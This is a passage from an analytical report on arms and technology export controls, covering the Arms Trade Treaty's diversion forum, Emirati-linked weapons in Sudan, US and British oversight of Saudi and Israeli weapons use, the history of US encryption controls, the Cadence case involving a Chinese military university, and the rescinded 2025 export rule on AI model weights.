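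The Diversion Information Exchange Forum's *Chair Working Paper on the Review of the Usefulness of the DIEF* (2024) covers the forum's first three meetings, at which six states gave seven presentations. None included information that would identify the people involved or the countries where the diversion took place. No state had supplied contact details for its enforcement authorities, although the rules invite states to do so. One state put its presentation on a public website, so the presentation presumably contained little that needed protecting. The chair cautioned that three meetings were too few for firm conclusions.

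The rules may discourage governments from speaking frankly. A government that wants to present a case involving another member or signatory must notify that state 30 days ahead and include any response in the presentation. It does not normally need the other state's consent, but the other state has a right of reply. These requirements are fair to the accused government, but they also give it a month to object in private. By January 2024, nobody had used the procedure.

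The treaty's members decided later that year that the forum's set-up was still suitable, according to *Diversion Information Exchange Forum (DIEF)*, a page on the treaty's official website. The forum held its seventh meeting in 2026. That year's conference thanked the states that had presented cases, without identifying them or the cases, and again encouraged governments to send enforcement officials and supply contact details.

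Members also have a separate online platform for exchanging information, but they have never used it for that purpose, as the Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) acknowledges. Most of the 20 states that answered a survey attributed this to a lack of awareness.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the forum has stopped any shipments. Its chair may brief other treaty meetings on general trends, but a state can block a briefing based on its own case. Officials may also exchange useful details informally, and those exchanges would not appear in the public record.

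### Guidance from the Wassenaar Arrangement and the European Union

The Wassenaar Arrangement gives more practical advice than the treaty about what to ask a buyer. Its list of common end-use assurances includes promises about final use, re-export and checks after delivery. The list is not binding, and participating states choose which items to use. The arrangement includes Russia and the United States, two big exporters that are not parties to the treaty, but it does not include China.

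The European Union's arms export criteria bind its members. A government must have reliable knowledge of the end use before it grants a licence, which generally requires a thoroughly checked certificate or other official document. One of the eight criteria covers diversion, and under it governments must consider the buyer's record on re-export and whether the buyer can control its own exports. The criteria also apply to everything on the EU's military list, including ammunition and many components that fall outside Article 11. The EU revised the criteria in April 2025 but left licensing decisions to national governments, so two members can reach different conclusions about the same buyer.

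### Arms from the Emirates in Sudan's war

Since April 2023 Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. The war has killed at least 59,000 people and displaced about 13 million. A UN arms embargo has covered Darfur, in western Sudan, since 2004.

Mcneil (2026), in *UN report details foreign networks fueling war in Sudan*, quotes a UN fact-finding mission that found "reasonable grounds to believe" a transnational network had supplied the RSF with weapons, logistics, training and foreign personnel. The mission said that people and companies operating from, registered in or linked to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had played "a significant role" in recruiting, paying for and transporting foreign fighters, and in other military support. In these findings, the mission did not say that the Emirati government sent the weapons.

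Foreign weapons and drones have helped sustain both sides, according to Reuters' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026). Investigators have linked several kinds of equipment on the RSF's side to the UAE:

- **Armoured vehicles with French equipment.** In November 2024 Amnesty International identified Emirati-made Nimr Ajban vehicles in Darfur. They carried the French Galix system, which launches smoke and decoys to protect a vehicle.
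- **Bulgarian mortar shells.** In April 2025 the broadcaster France 24 traced shells from a captured convoy to a Bulgarian manufacturer. Bulgaria confirmed that it had exported them to the UAE in 2019 and said that nobody had asked its permission to re-export them.
- **Chinese howitzers and guided bombs.** In May 2025 Amnesty identified AH-4 howitzers and GB50A bombs. The UAE was the only country known to have bought the howitzer from China, and at least one bomb dated from 2024.
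- **British engines and training equipment.** In October 2025 *The Guardian* reported on British engines for Nimr vehicles and British target systems for small-arms training. Its evidence came from files that Sudan's army had compiled for the UN Security Council, so it needs more caution.

The Bulgarian shells are the best-documented case because the exporting government confirmed who bought them, but the record doesn't show what happened between their delivery to the UAE and their capture in Sudan. The UAE could have sent them to the RSF, or given them to an ally elsewhere who passed them on. The case for the howitzers is weaker because it depends on no one else having bought them. An Emirati official replied that the weapon had been on the international market for nearly a decade.

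The UAE denies the whole account. Ata, in *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*, quotes its mission in Geneva as saying it has not provided "arms or any related materiel to any party in Sudan" since the war began. The UAE also called on the UN to extend the arms embargo on Darfur to all of Sudan.

UN experts have since sent the Security Council a confidential report on the fighters, which arrived in early November 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Report Says UAE Firm Hired Colombian Mercenaries to Fight in Sudan* (2026). It reportedly says that an Abu Dhabi security company with links to the ruling family recruited hundreds of former Colombian soldiers and deployed them alongside the RSF. PassBlue's *UN Report of Emirates' Role in Sudanese War* (2026) reports that the UAE responded with another long denial. The Arms Trade Treaty would not cover this recruitment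 even if every detail were true, because it regulates weapons and not soldiers.

### How the treaty applies to these weapons

The UAE has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so it has no duty under Article 8 to help exporters get end-use information, and none under Article 11 to prevent diversion. Bulgaria, France, Britain and China are all parties now. But most of the equipment investigators found falls outside Article 11 anyway:

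| Equipment | Made in | Does Article 11 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nimr Ajban vehicles | UAE | Yes, but the UAE is not a party |
| Galix systems | France | Probably not, as vehicle equipment |
| Mortar shells | Bulgaria | No, as ammunition |
| AH-4 howitzers | China | Yes, but the UAE bought its howitzers before China joined |
| GB50A bombs | China | Probably not, as munitions |
| Engines and target systems | Britain | Probably not |

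Bulgaria still had to assess the shells under Article 7 before exporting them, and the EU's criterion on diversion also applied. Now that the evidence is public, any party considering a new sale of arms or ammunition to the UAE should take it into account. The treaty encourages parties to reassess licences they have already granted, but does not require it.

Exporters have done little in public. Britain called at the Security Council for the UN to publish its experts' findings, but continued to license military exports to the UAE. allAfrica's *UK Call to Publish Darfur Experts' Report Raises Questions Over Military Exports* (2026), a story from Sudan's state news agency, gives figures for the category that includes military aircraft, drones and their engines. The value of British licences rose from £4 million in 2023 to £87 million in 2024, then fell to £77 million in 2025. The Sudanese official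 who cited these figures works for one side in the war, and the figures do not show that any of this equipment reached Sudan. They do suggest that Britain did not cut off such exports in response to the reports. The US Senate voted down attempts in June 2025 to block sales of helicopters and F-16 parts to the UAE, though the United States has no duties under the treaty.

Switzerland reacted much more strongly in 2012, before the treaty existed, when it stopped processing licences for the UAE over a single grenade. The difference probably has more to do with how much each government values its relationship with the UAE than with the wording of any treaty.

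The UAE attended the treaty's conference in August 2026, as did Britain, Bulgaria, France and China. One civil society group submitted a paper on the RSF's access to weapons. None of the conference's decisions mentioned Sudan.

### What difference the treaty has made

Critics can point to Sudan as evidence that the treaty changed little. Wilton Park (2025), a British government agency that hosts policy discussions, noted that no forum reviews how effectively states carry out the treaty, and that members interpret some provisions differently. The annual conference reviews implementation in general but does not judge individual governments' licences.

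By March 2026, 68 per cent of the states required to report on their 2024 arms trade had done so, though late reports usually raise this figure over time. Governments had restricted 31 per cent of the submitted reports to other treaty members, so journalists and most legislators could not read them.

Defenders of the treaty can point to countries that had few controls before it. Wilton Park credits the treaty with stronger national rules and greater transparency, though it found the effect on human suffering harder to measure. The treaty's trust fund has paid for 119 projects to help governments implement it. This help could matter a great deal to a state that has never had a proper licensing office, but it matters much less to France or Norway, which were reporting arms exports to their parliaments before the treaty existed.

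The treaty has also given courts in at least some countries a standard to apply. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court relied partly on the treaty when ordering the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel. In June 2025 the High Court in London rejected a challenge to Britain's supply of F-35 parts, and declined to enforce treaty obligations that Parliament had not made part of domestic law. Both cases concerned what the authorised buyer might do with the parts. A lawsuit over diversion would be harder to win under the treaty, because a government could argue that it had assessed the risk and considered ways to reduce it, which is most of what Article 11 requires.

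## When the authorised buyer misuses the weapons: Yemen and Gaza

A Bulgarian mortar shell in the hands of a Sudanese militia is itself evidence of a problem, because nobody had authorised the militia to have it. When a Saudi aircraft drops a guided bomb on a hospital, the dispute is over how Saudi Arabia used the bomb. A trace would only lead back to the authorised buyer, because Saudi Arabia bought the bomb lawfully and kept it until the aircraft released it.

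Whether a strike was lawful is harder to settle than who held the weapon. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, but they allow an attack on a military target even if the attacker expects civilians to die, unless those deaths would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. To judge a strike, a supplier therefore has to find out what the air crew and their commanders were aiming at and what they knew, which it cannot learn from Golden Sentry's annual counts.

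### The air war in Yemen

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia, with the UAE as its other main member, began bombing the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that had seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa. The UN estimates that by August 2021 the coalition had carried out about 23,000 airstrikes, killing or injuring more than 18,000 civilians.

The United States provided at least $54.6 billion of military support to the two countries from fiscal 2015 to 2021, according to GAO's *Yemen* (2022). Nearly all of this was the value of sales agreements signed in those years, not of weapons delivered. The total included air defence missiles and maintenance as well as bombs. The State Department also licensed $32 billion of commercial sales to them from 2015 to 2020.

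Investigators sometimes identified the weapon from its fragments. *Campaign Against Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade* (Etherton, Irwin and Singh, 2019), a judgment of the English Court of Appeal, describes a UN panel's findings on the bombing of Abs hospital on 15 August 2016, which killed 19 people and injured 24. A fragment at the scene came from the rear wing of a Paveway II guided bomb, which the judgment describes as a munition supplied by Britain.

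The coalition admitted the strike but called it a mistake. Its investigators said that aircraft had followed a vehicle from a gathering of Houthi leaders and hit it beside a building with no hospital markings. The UN panel found that the vehicle was a civilian car bringing wounded people to the hospital, and that the coalition should have known the car had entered the hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the hospital, routinely sent its coordinates to the coalition. The fragment identifies the type of bomb but is not evidence of what the crew believed about the car.

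Two months later the coalition dropped two guided bombs on a funeral in Sanaa attended by about 1,000 people. The UN counted 132 dead. In 2018 the coalition hit a school bus, reportedly with an American bomb, and killed about 40 children. It later admitted that the bus strike was an error.

### Partial pauses in American support

The United States repeatedly restricted its support, but never stopped selling to Saudi Arabia altogether.

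- **December 2016:** The Obama administration halted a planned sale of guided munitions. The Trump administration revived it the next year.
- **November 2018:** The United States stopped refuelling coalition aircraft in mid-air, by agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- **May 2019:** The Secretary of State declared an emergency, which allowed arms sales to go ahead without the usual waiting period in Congress.
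- **February 2021:** President Biden announced an end to American support for offensive operations in Yemen, including "relevant arms sales". The State Department paused two munitions sales.
- **August 2024:** The Biden administration lifted its restrictions on offensive weapons for Saudi Arabia.

The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons was never precise. State Department officials told GAO that they had no specific definition of either and considered the threats to Saudi Arabia case by case. In November 2021 they approved air-to-air missiles, which are easy to justify as defensive because they cannot hit targets on the ground. A fighter aircraft or a spare engine would be harder to classify.

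### What American officials investigated

GAO found in 2022 that the Defense Department had not reported any possible misuse of American arms by Saudi Arabia or the UAE in Yemen, and that the State Department could not provide evidence that it had investigated any. These findings covered government-to-government sales from fiscal 2015 to 2021.

The two departments did investigate possible transfers, but the US government could not produce an investigation of any of the thousands of airstrikes. In 2020 officials looked into whether the UAE had given American armoured vehicles to its partners in Yemen without permission. They also investigated a claim that Saudi Arabia had air-dropped two anti-tank missiles there in 2015 and lost control of them.

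Part of the explanation is that neither department had defined "misuse" or "unauthorized use", and officials at both said that harm to civilians would not necessarily count. Pentagon policy required embassy teams to report any sign that a buyer was using American arms against anything other than legitimate military targets, but the Pentagon's arms sales agency expected a report only if a team had credible information that the buyer had broken the laws of war. The military command for the region did not know how the teams would get such information. The team in Saudi Arabia did not track whether the Saudis were using American equipment in Yemen, and generally did not consider past use when it prepared new sales.

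In 2018, Congress passed a law requiring the Secretary of State to certify three times whether the two governments were taking steps to reduce harm to civilians, including by complying with the rules on American arms. In the memorandum supporting the first certification, the State Department said that they were complying "with rare exception" but did not say what the exceptions were. It never submitted the other two, arguing that the end of refuelling had made them unnecessary, which GAO disputed.

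The State Department told GAO that it had routinely investigated reports of civilian harm and unauthorised use. GAO replied that none of the investigations it had seen concerned unauthorised use.

### The civilian harm process

In response to GAO's 2022 findings, the State Department set up a procedure called the Civilian Harm Incident Response Guidance in August 2023. It applied to American weapons worldwide. GAO's *Human Rights* (2025) describes its three stages:

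1. **Incident analysis.** Officials decide whether it is more likely than not that civilians came to harm and that an authorised foreign government was using American equipment. If not, they close the case.
2. **Policy impact assessment.** Officials consider whether the incident may have broken international law, the sales agreement or other rules, and recommend a response.
3. **Department action.** Officials draw up a plan to carry out the response and get it approved.

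The first stage does not require officials to decide whether the strike was lawful, so they could discard irrelevant reports without knowing what the pilot intended. The department expected to complete each case within two months, but it had completed none by 4 April 2025, about 20 months after the process began.

| Position on 4 April 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Closed after incident analysis | 54 |
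| Incident analysis under way | 98 |
| Waiting for incident analysis | 473 |
| Policy impact assessment | 2 |
| Department action | 7 |
| **Total received** | **634** |

Most of the reports came from the war in Gaza, and a single source had submitted 472 incidents at once. Officials estimated that each case took about 100 hours. At that rate, the 571 cases still in the first stage would have taken the five full-time staff more than five years, although the department had also borrowed some people from other offices.

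The backlog would have been much longer if outsiders could have submitted reports. Only US government personnel could do so, and nobody was specifically assigned to search public sources. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths in war, had counted more than 8,000 incidents in Gaza by February 2025. GAO recommended finding a way to take in reports from outsiders. The department replied that a public reporting channel would be impractical given its staffing, and unnecessary because it already considered information from charities and the media.

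Just Security's *State's Program for Responding to Civilian Harm Caused by American Weapons Falls Short* questions the State Department's explanation that it had not expected to use the process in wars with thousands of allegations. The department created the process because of the war in Yemen, which had also produced thousands of allegations. The department was short of staff, but that does not fully explain why seven cases that had already reached the last stage produced no approved plan.

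In December 2025 the State Department told GAO that it no longer used the process, because no law required it and the department would not have enough resources for it. A month later the department said it still tracked civilian harm to inform its reviews of arms sales. GAO still lists its 2022 recommendation to write such guidance as implemented.

### The 2024 memorandum on assurances

In February 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 20, which required governments receiving certain American weapons to promise in writing that they would use them in accordance with the laws of war and would not arbitrarily obstruct American-backed humanitarian aid. The State Department then had to judge whether each promise was credible.

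Seven countries that the department considered to be in active conflict had to give their assurances by 24 March. In May the department reported to Congress that all seven were credible and reliable enough for supplies to continue. GAO summarises what the report said about Israel:

- It was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons inconsistently with its obligations.
- Israel had not shared complete information that would allow the department to verify whether it had used the weapons covered by the memorandum in specific alleged violations.
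- The department had not reached definitive conclusions about specific incidents.

The department accepted Israel's promise anyway. An assurance is about future conduct, so a buyer can credibly promise to do better after a violation. But the buyer's record is one of the main pieces of evidence a supplier has for judging that promise, and the department thought it reasonable to conclude that Israel's record included violations.

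By February 2025 the department had obtained 67 assurances and judged 66 of them credible. It was still reviewing the other one when the Trump administration withdrew the memorandum on 21 February. The department had not paused any transfers because of the memorandum.

The general arms transfer policy changed in a similar way. The 2018 version prohibited a transfer if the United States had "actual knowledge" that the buyer would use the arms for atrocities. In 2023 the Biden administration lowered the threshold to "more likely than not" and promised "appropriate monitoring". State Department officials said their existing procedures already covered the new policy. They created no new procedures and stopped no transfers because of it. The Trump administration restored the 2018 version in March 2025.

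### The British cases on arms for Saudi Arabia

Under British guidance, ministers were not to grant a licence if there was a clear risk that the buyer might use the items in a serious violation of the laws of war. In December 2015 the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, asked the courts to review the government's decision to keep licensing arms for Saudi Arabia. CAAT lost in the High Court in 2017 and appealed.

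The Ministry of Defence logged alleged incidents in Yemen in a spreadsheet called the Tracker. Early versions had a column headed "IHL breach?" (international humanitarian law, the formal name for the laws of war), but officials never filled it in for any incident. They decided to change the heading in about July 2016, and no document records the decision or the reasons for it.

The government argued that its role was to assess future risk, not to act as a court, and that a country outside the conflict would struggle to decide whether each past strike had broken the law. In June 2019 Etherton and colleagues accepted that officials could not answer that question for every incident, but held that they could for many and had at least to try. They found the government's position inconsistent with ministers' claim to be much better informed than the UN or charities. They added that Britain was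 relying on Saudi promises and on its own training of Saudi forces, and could not tell whether either was working unless it knew whether violations were continuing.

The court sent the decision back to the minister, according to Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers acted in the case. The judges did not find that Saudi Arabia had broken the law, and CAAT had not asked them to stop the exports. In July 2020 the government decided to go on granting licences, having concluded that any violations were isolated incidents. CAAT challenged that decision too. The High Court dismissed the case in June 2023, finding "continuing rationality" in the government's risk assessment, according to AFP's *UK court rejects bid for legal review of Saudi arms sales* (2023).

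CAAT's victory in 2019 therefore changed how the government had to reach its decision, but not the decision itself.

### F-35 parts that may reach Israel

By the time of the war in Gaza, the British government had a team that analysed whether incidents might have broken the laws of war. In July 2024 officials changed their assessment and concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with those laws. The Foreign Secretary then advised that there was a clear risk that Israel might use British equipment in a serious violation, and called this "the only conclusion available to him". On 2 September the government suspended about 30 export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza.

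Britain exempted F-35 fighter parts from the suspension. It is the only supplier of many critical components, such as ejection seats, and sends spares to a shared pool that all F-35 operators draw on, including Israel. The suspension still applied in principle to parts that officials could identify as going to Israel, but they generally could not tell who would receive a part sent to the pool. The Defence Secretary advised that Britain could not cut off Israel alone without affecting the entire F-35 programme, and that a wider halt would weaken NATO and harm international peace and security.

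Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception. The High Court refused permission for the case to proceed in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn, 2025), the ruling in which it also declined to enforce the Arms Trade Treaty. The judges described the exception as a decision to stay in the F-35 programme, even though some British parts would end up in Israeli aircraft. Al-Haq argued that Britain should have tried to persuade its partners to stop supplying Israel. The government had considered this and rejected it because it saw no realistic prospect of success. The judges, who had seen secret evidence on the point, thought that decision was rational.

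Al-Haq lost again on 12 November 2025, when the Court of Appeal refused it permission to appeal in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025). CAAT quotes Lord Justice Dingemans as saying that such matters were "the domain of the democratically accountable executive". Al-Haq's *Our Legal Challenge Against the UK's Licensing of Weapons to Israel Concludes* (2025) confirms that this ended the case.

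The two disputes turned out differently partly because the government justified its decisions differently. In the Saudi case it claimed to be applying its licensing criteria, so the court could ask whether it had applied them rationally. In the F-35 case it openly departed from the criteria, which they allow if ministers announce the measure to Parliament. Two of Al-Haq's three proposed grounds of appeal failed for this reason. Al-Haq's defeat showed that the government could avoid being held to its own criteria, as it had been when CAAT won, by announcing an exception.

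### Whether the suppliers wanted an answer

Critics argue that assurances failed because suppliers did not want to know whether buyers were breaking them. Responsible Statecraft's *Officials still 'don't know' if US arms were used to kill Yemeni civilians*, for example, contends that US agencies could have tracked how Saudi Arabia used American arms, but that such inquiries got in the way of sales.

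The empty column in the British spreadsheet supports the critics, as does the American habit of investigating missing equipment but not airstrikes. The State Department's lists of banned units also lend them some support. American law generally prohibits assistance to any foreign military unit credibly implicated in a gross violation of human rights, such as torture or unlawful killing. GAO reports that the department has special review groups for four countries. By February 2025 their work had led it to ban 11 units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan and three in Egypt, but none in Israel. The bans show that American officials can reach findings about a partner's forces when they choose to. The absence of Israeli units does not prove favouritism, because the rule allows an exception if the government concerned is bringing the offenders to justice.

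But Etherton and colleagues, who saw the secret evidence, accepted that British officials had considered outside evidence about Yemen whenever a concern arose and that their analysis was "rigorous and robust". When a UN panel listed 119 allegations, the Ministry of Defence reviewed them and added 39 to its spreadsheet. The officials collected a great deal of information but did not go on to reach a conclusion.

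This suggests that the British and American governments were more reluctant to conclude that violations had occurred than to learn about them. Finding a pattern of violations would have made it much harder for British ministers to say that there was no clear risk. American law requires a report to Congress on a possible substantial violation, and that process can end in a ban on sales. In September 2024 Britain did make such a finding about Israel and suspended licences as a result, but it exempted F-35 parts, where a suspension would have done the most harm to Britain and its allies.

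### What an outsider can judge

Defenders of the suppliers reply that nobody outside the buyer's command can reliably judge a single strike. At Abs hospital, for example, the coalition and the UN panel agreed about the bomb but disagreed about the car. According to Males and Steyn, the British team working on Gaza also lacked reliable information about specific incidents, had to deal with deliberate misinformation, and could get only limited information from Israel.

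This is a strong argument against expecting a verdict on every strike. It is a weaker reason for reaching no view at all, because a supplier deciding on the next licence needs to estimate the risk of misuse, not prove that a particular strike was unlawful. Britain based its finding about Israel mainly on Israel's treatment of detainees and the war's effect on civilians, including damage to water and sanitation, rather than on targeting data. Aid workers and released prisoners can describe these without access to a military headquarters.

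### Whether quiet influence works better than a cutoff

Another defence of continued supply is that a supplier who stays involved can make the buyer more careful. Human Rights Watch's *US Government Watchdog Finds Flawed Weapons Monitoring Yemen* (2022) notes that successive American administrations said they were helping the coalition to reduce civilian casualties through better targeting.

Some evidence supports this. US Air Force advisers reported that Saudi forces made "clear and substantial progress" between October 2017 and February 2019, and in 2024 the Pentagon judged that Saudi planning of airstrikes had improved over five years. But the Pentagon was assessing its own work, and the school bus was bombed during the period in which the advisers reported progress. A former State Department adviser to the Saudi military told GAO that he had seen only temporary improvements. He thought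 most of the civilian casualties came from strikes on targets that crews found at short notice, while the American training concentrated on strikes planned in advance. The Air Force advisers had no access to the Saudi cell that ran the short-notice strikes.

GAO recommended in 2022 that the Pentagon fully assess whether its advice and training had reduced civilian harm. In March 2026 officials told GAO that they had needed to shift priorities, and the recommendation was still open.

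A supplier can also withdraw some of its support and try to keep its influence. After the funeral bombing in 2016, the State Department stopped mentoring the coalition while the Pentagon continued its operational support. *Integrating Civilian Protection into Security Assistance* (2024), by the American research organisation CNA, argues that the United States should have done the reverse. Cutting back operational support and keeping the mentors would have reduced American help with the bombing while retaining the people best placed to make it less deadly. The proposal is sensible, but it assumes that Saudi Arabia would have kept listening to American advisers after losing some of the support it wanted more than their advice.

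## Export controls on encryption and other software

A supplier that stops selling bombs can expect the buyer to run out of them, but a buyer can keep using software indefinitely and copy it at almost no cost. The United States nevertheless tried for decades to control exports of encryption software much as it controls missiles, and largely gave up between 1996 and 2000. Most of the remaining software controls apply to particular customers or uses.

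### How the United States limited encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. Until late 1996, most encryption products were on the US munitions list, along with tanks and fighter aircraft, and companies usually needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a say in licensing decisions and had little reason to want strong encryption to spread.

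In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market programs quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. The table shows how long 100 computers would take to try every key if each tested a million keys a second. On average, they would find the right one in half that time.

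| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 3 hours |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 23 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^23 years |

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find the key to a message encrypted with the 40-bit version, mostly using about 120 workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

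The 40-bit limit therefore left foreign customers open to a graduate student with access to a computer lab, as well as to the NSA.

### Why the government gave way

In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system in which someone keeps a spare key that the authorities can demand. Foreign customers had little reason to want a product with key recovery. At the end of 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, and in January 2000 it let companies export products with keys of any length to most non-government buyers after a one-time technical review.

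By then strong encryption was available abroad for free. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread overseas through the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His company later printed the program's source code (the instructions programmers write) in books, which it could export legally. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

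Foreign companies also sold substitutes. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that the controls were costing them sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone who wanted it. That year, more than half the members of the House of Representatives co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

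The government was also at risk of losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code was speech and that the licence requirement was censorship. A district judge agreed, and so did an appeals panel in May 1999, by two votes to one. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The appeals court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before they did. In 2003 a judge dismissed what was left of the case.

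Bernstein's case therefore never produced a binding appellate precedent, although another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. The litigation probably helped secure the exemption for published code. Commercial pressure better explains why companies became free to sell finished products, because the Bernstein panel had limited its ruling to source code.

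The controls did have an effect while they lasted. Most foreigners who used American software in the mid-1990s had weak encryption, because few people go looking for a stronger browser, and this presumably made the NSA's work easier. But weak encryption outlived the policy. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the short keys of the 1990s.

### What remains of the encryption rules

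Exporters must still classify an encryption product by what it does and how strong its encryption is. They can then export ordinary phones and browsers almost anywhere, but not to embargoed countries or banned customers. For more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment, the exporter must send technical details to the Commerce Department and normally wait 30 days. It must also report sales of many of these products twice a year.

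Some encryption products need a licence if the buyer is a foreign government body outside a list of mostly allied countries. An American company might be able to sell a powerful router to a private bank without a licence but need one to sell the same router to the interior ministry of the same country. This rule depends on the exporter knowing who its customer is.

Published source code is exempt. If the code uses non-standard cryptography, whoever posts it must email its location to the Commerce Department and the NSA, but anyone can download it.

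### Exports without a shipment

An intangible transfer is the export of software or know-how by download, email, remote access or teaching, with no physical shipment. If an engineer in California emails controlled design software to a customer in Shanghai, she has exported it just as if she had mailed a disc, but there is no parcel for customs officers to inspect.

A "deemed export" can take place entirely inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in Texas, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, unless the employee is a permanent resident. Arms law has a similar rule, and in 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, partly for letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with restricted data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year prison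 sentence.

### How Cadence supplied a Chinese military university

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, makes software and hardware for designing chips. From 2015 to 2020 it supplied China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to the country's Central Military Commission, without the required licences. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) sets out what the company admitted.

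The Commerce Department had put the university (NUDT) on its Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American parts in supercomputers thought to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's records listed the customer as the Central South CAD Center (CSCC), at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. NUDT had an address at 54 Deya Road in the same city. Cadence had used the CSCC name since at least 2002 and its sales staff kept using it after the listing, so nobody had to set up a front company.

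Cadence made at least 56 unlawful exports to the university. Seventeen were sales of software, seven were sales of chip-design technology, and the rest were sales or loans of hardware. University staff downloaded software from Cadence's website, and Cadence employees emailed licence keys to university addresses. Technicians also installed hardware on the campus, which was a military facility.

Several people in the sales organisation knew enough to stop the exports:

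- **The head of sales in China** told colleagues in May 2015 to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".
- **A regional sales director** gave a presentation in 2016 that described the university as under an American embargo.
- **The account executive** told one of the university's professors in 2016 that they could keep using the CSCC name, or any other. In 2020, commissions that may have come from this account made up almost half of the executive's pay.
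- **The vice-president of sales for Asia** often met the head of CSCC. When an invitation he had sent to a manager at the university bounced, he wrote that his "invitation to CSCC is rejected".

Until 2019 Cadence had only one export control officer. That officer had emailed staff about the listing the day it happened and trained the sales team to report warning signs, but some of the sales staff hid the connection from compliance staff.

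In mid-2020, new American rules on military customers prompted Cadence's compliance staff to review the company's Chinese accounts. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but Cadence's own files contained the university email addresses and showed that its hardware was on the campus. Cadence cut CSCC off that September.

Cadence then let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip company with close links to the university. Phytium first signed an assurance that its products would not support military items and that nobody on the Entity List would use Cadence's tools. That December, a Cadence employee wrote in an email that colleagues knew CSCC and Phytium were "the same customer". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Cadence a subpoena in February 2021. Cadence put Phytium on hold on 31 March, eight days before BIS added Phytium itself to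 the Entity List.

Cadence pleaded guilty to conspiracy. BIS (2025) imposed a civil penalty of $95 million, and the criminal fine and forfeiture came to nearly $118 million. Each agency gave credit for part of what Cadence paid the other, which reduced the total to just over $140 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. That is about three times the $45.3 million value of the exports to CSCC. Prosecutors gave Cadence only partial credit for cooperating because it had not volunteered some relevant messages or offered interviews with certain employees in China.

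### Controlling customers and controlling copies

The Cadence case was at best a limited success for export controls. They eventually ended the university's supply of American design tools, but only more than five years after its listing. Cadence had a California office that officials could subpoena, years of incriminating email, and a lot to lose. Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP even if prosecutors had convicted him, and people abroad could keep using it without his help.

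Chip-design software is easier to control than PGP because customers usually need new licence keys, updates and technical support. Losing these hurts a customer even if it keeps the files it has downloaded. The plea agreement does not mention the university returning anything.

Controls on known customers also give companies a reason to look for breaches themselves. Miller & Chevalier report that in June 2026 the German company Bosch received a penalty of about $36 million over sensors and automotive software for the Chinese company Huawei. Bosch had made the products in Germany, but it still needed American licences because it had used American-origin technology. Bosch reported itself, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

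A customer can still evade these controls by using another name, as NUDT did. Encryption controls had a worse weakness, because a single published copy could defeat them.

### The short-lived control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS extended export controls to the weights of some AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers and set licence requirements for advanced chips and model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Applications to export these weights to China faced a presumption of denial.

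The rule exempted open weights, which anyone can download. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its model to one hospital in Brazil, but not to post the same model online, where the Chinese army could download it. BIS had a practical reason for the exemption, because nobody can recall weights after publication. Restricting publication might also have led to another case like Bernstein's. The government would have had a somewhat better argument this time, since programmers read source code to understand ideas, while hardly anyone reads weights for that purpose.

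A control on closed weights looks more workable than the old limits on encryption. Few companies have the most advanced closed models, and they have commercial reasons to guard them, whereas Zimmermann wanted people to copy his program, PGP. But a licence requirement would not prevent theft, and a thief who posted the weights online would cause the same problem as PGP did.

The control was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply in full, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* calls the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have alienated American allies. As of mid-2026, BIS had not formally repealed the rule but planned to do so by the end of September.

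### Whether renting computing power is an export

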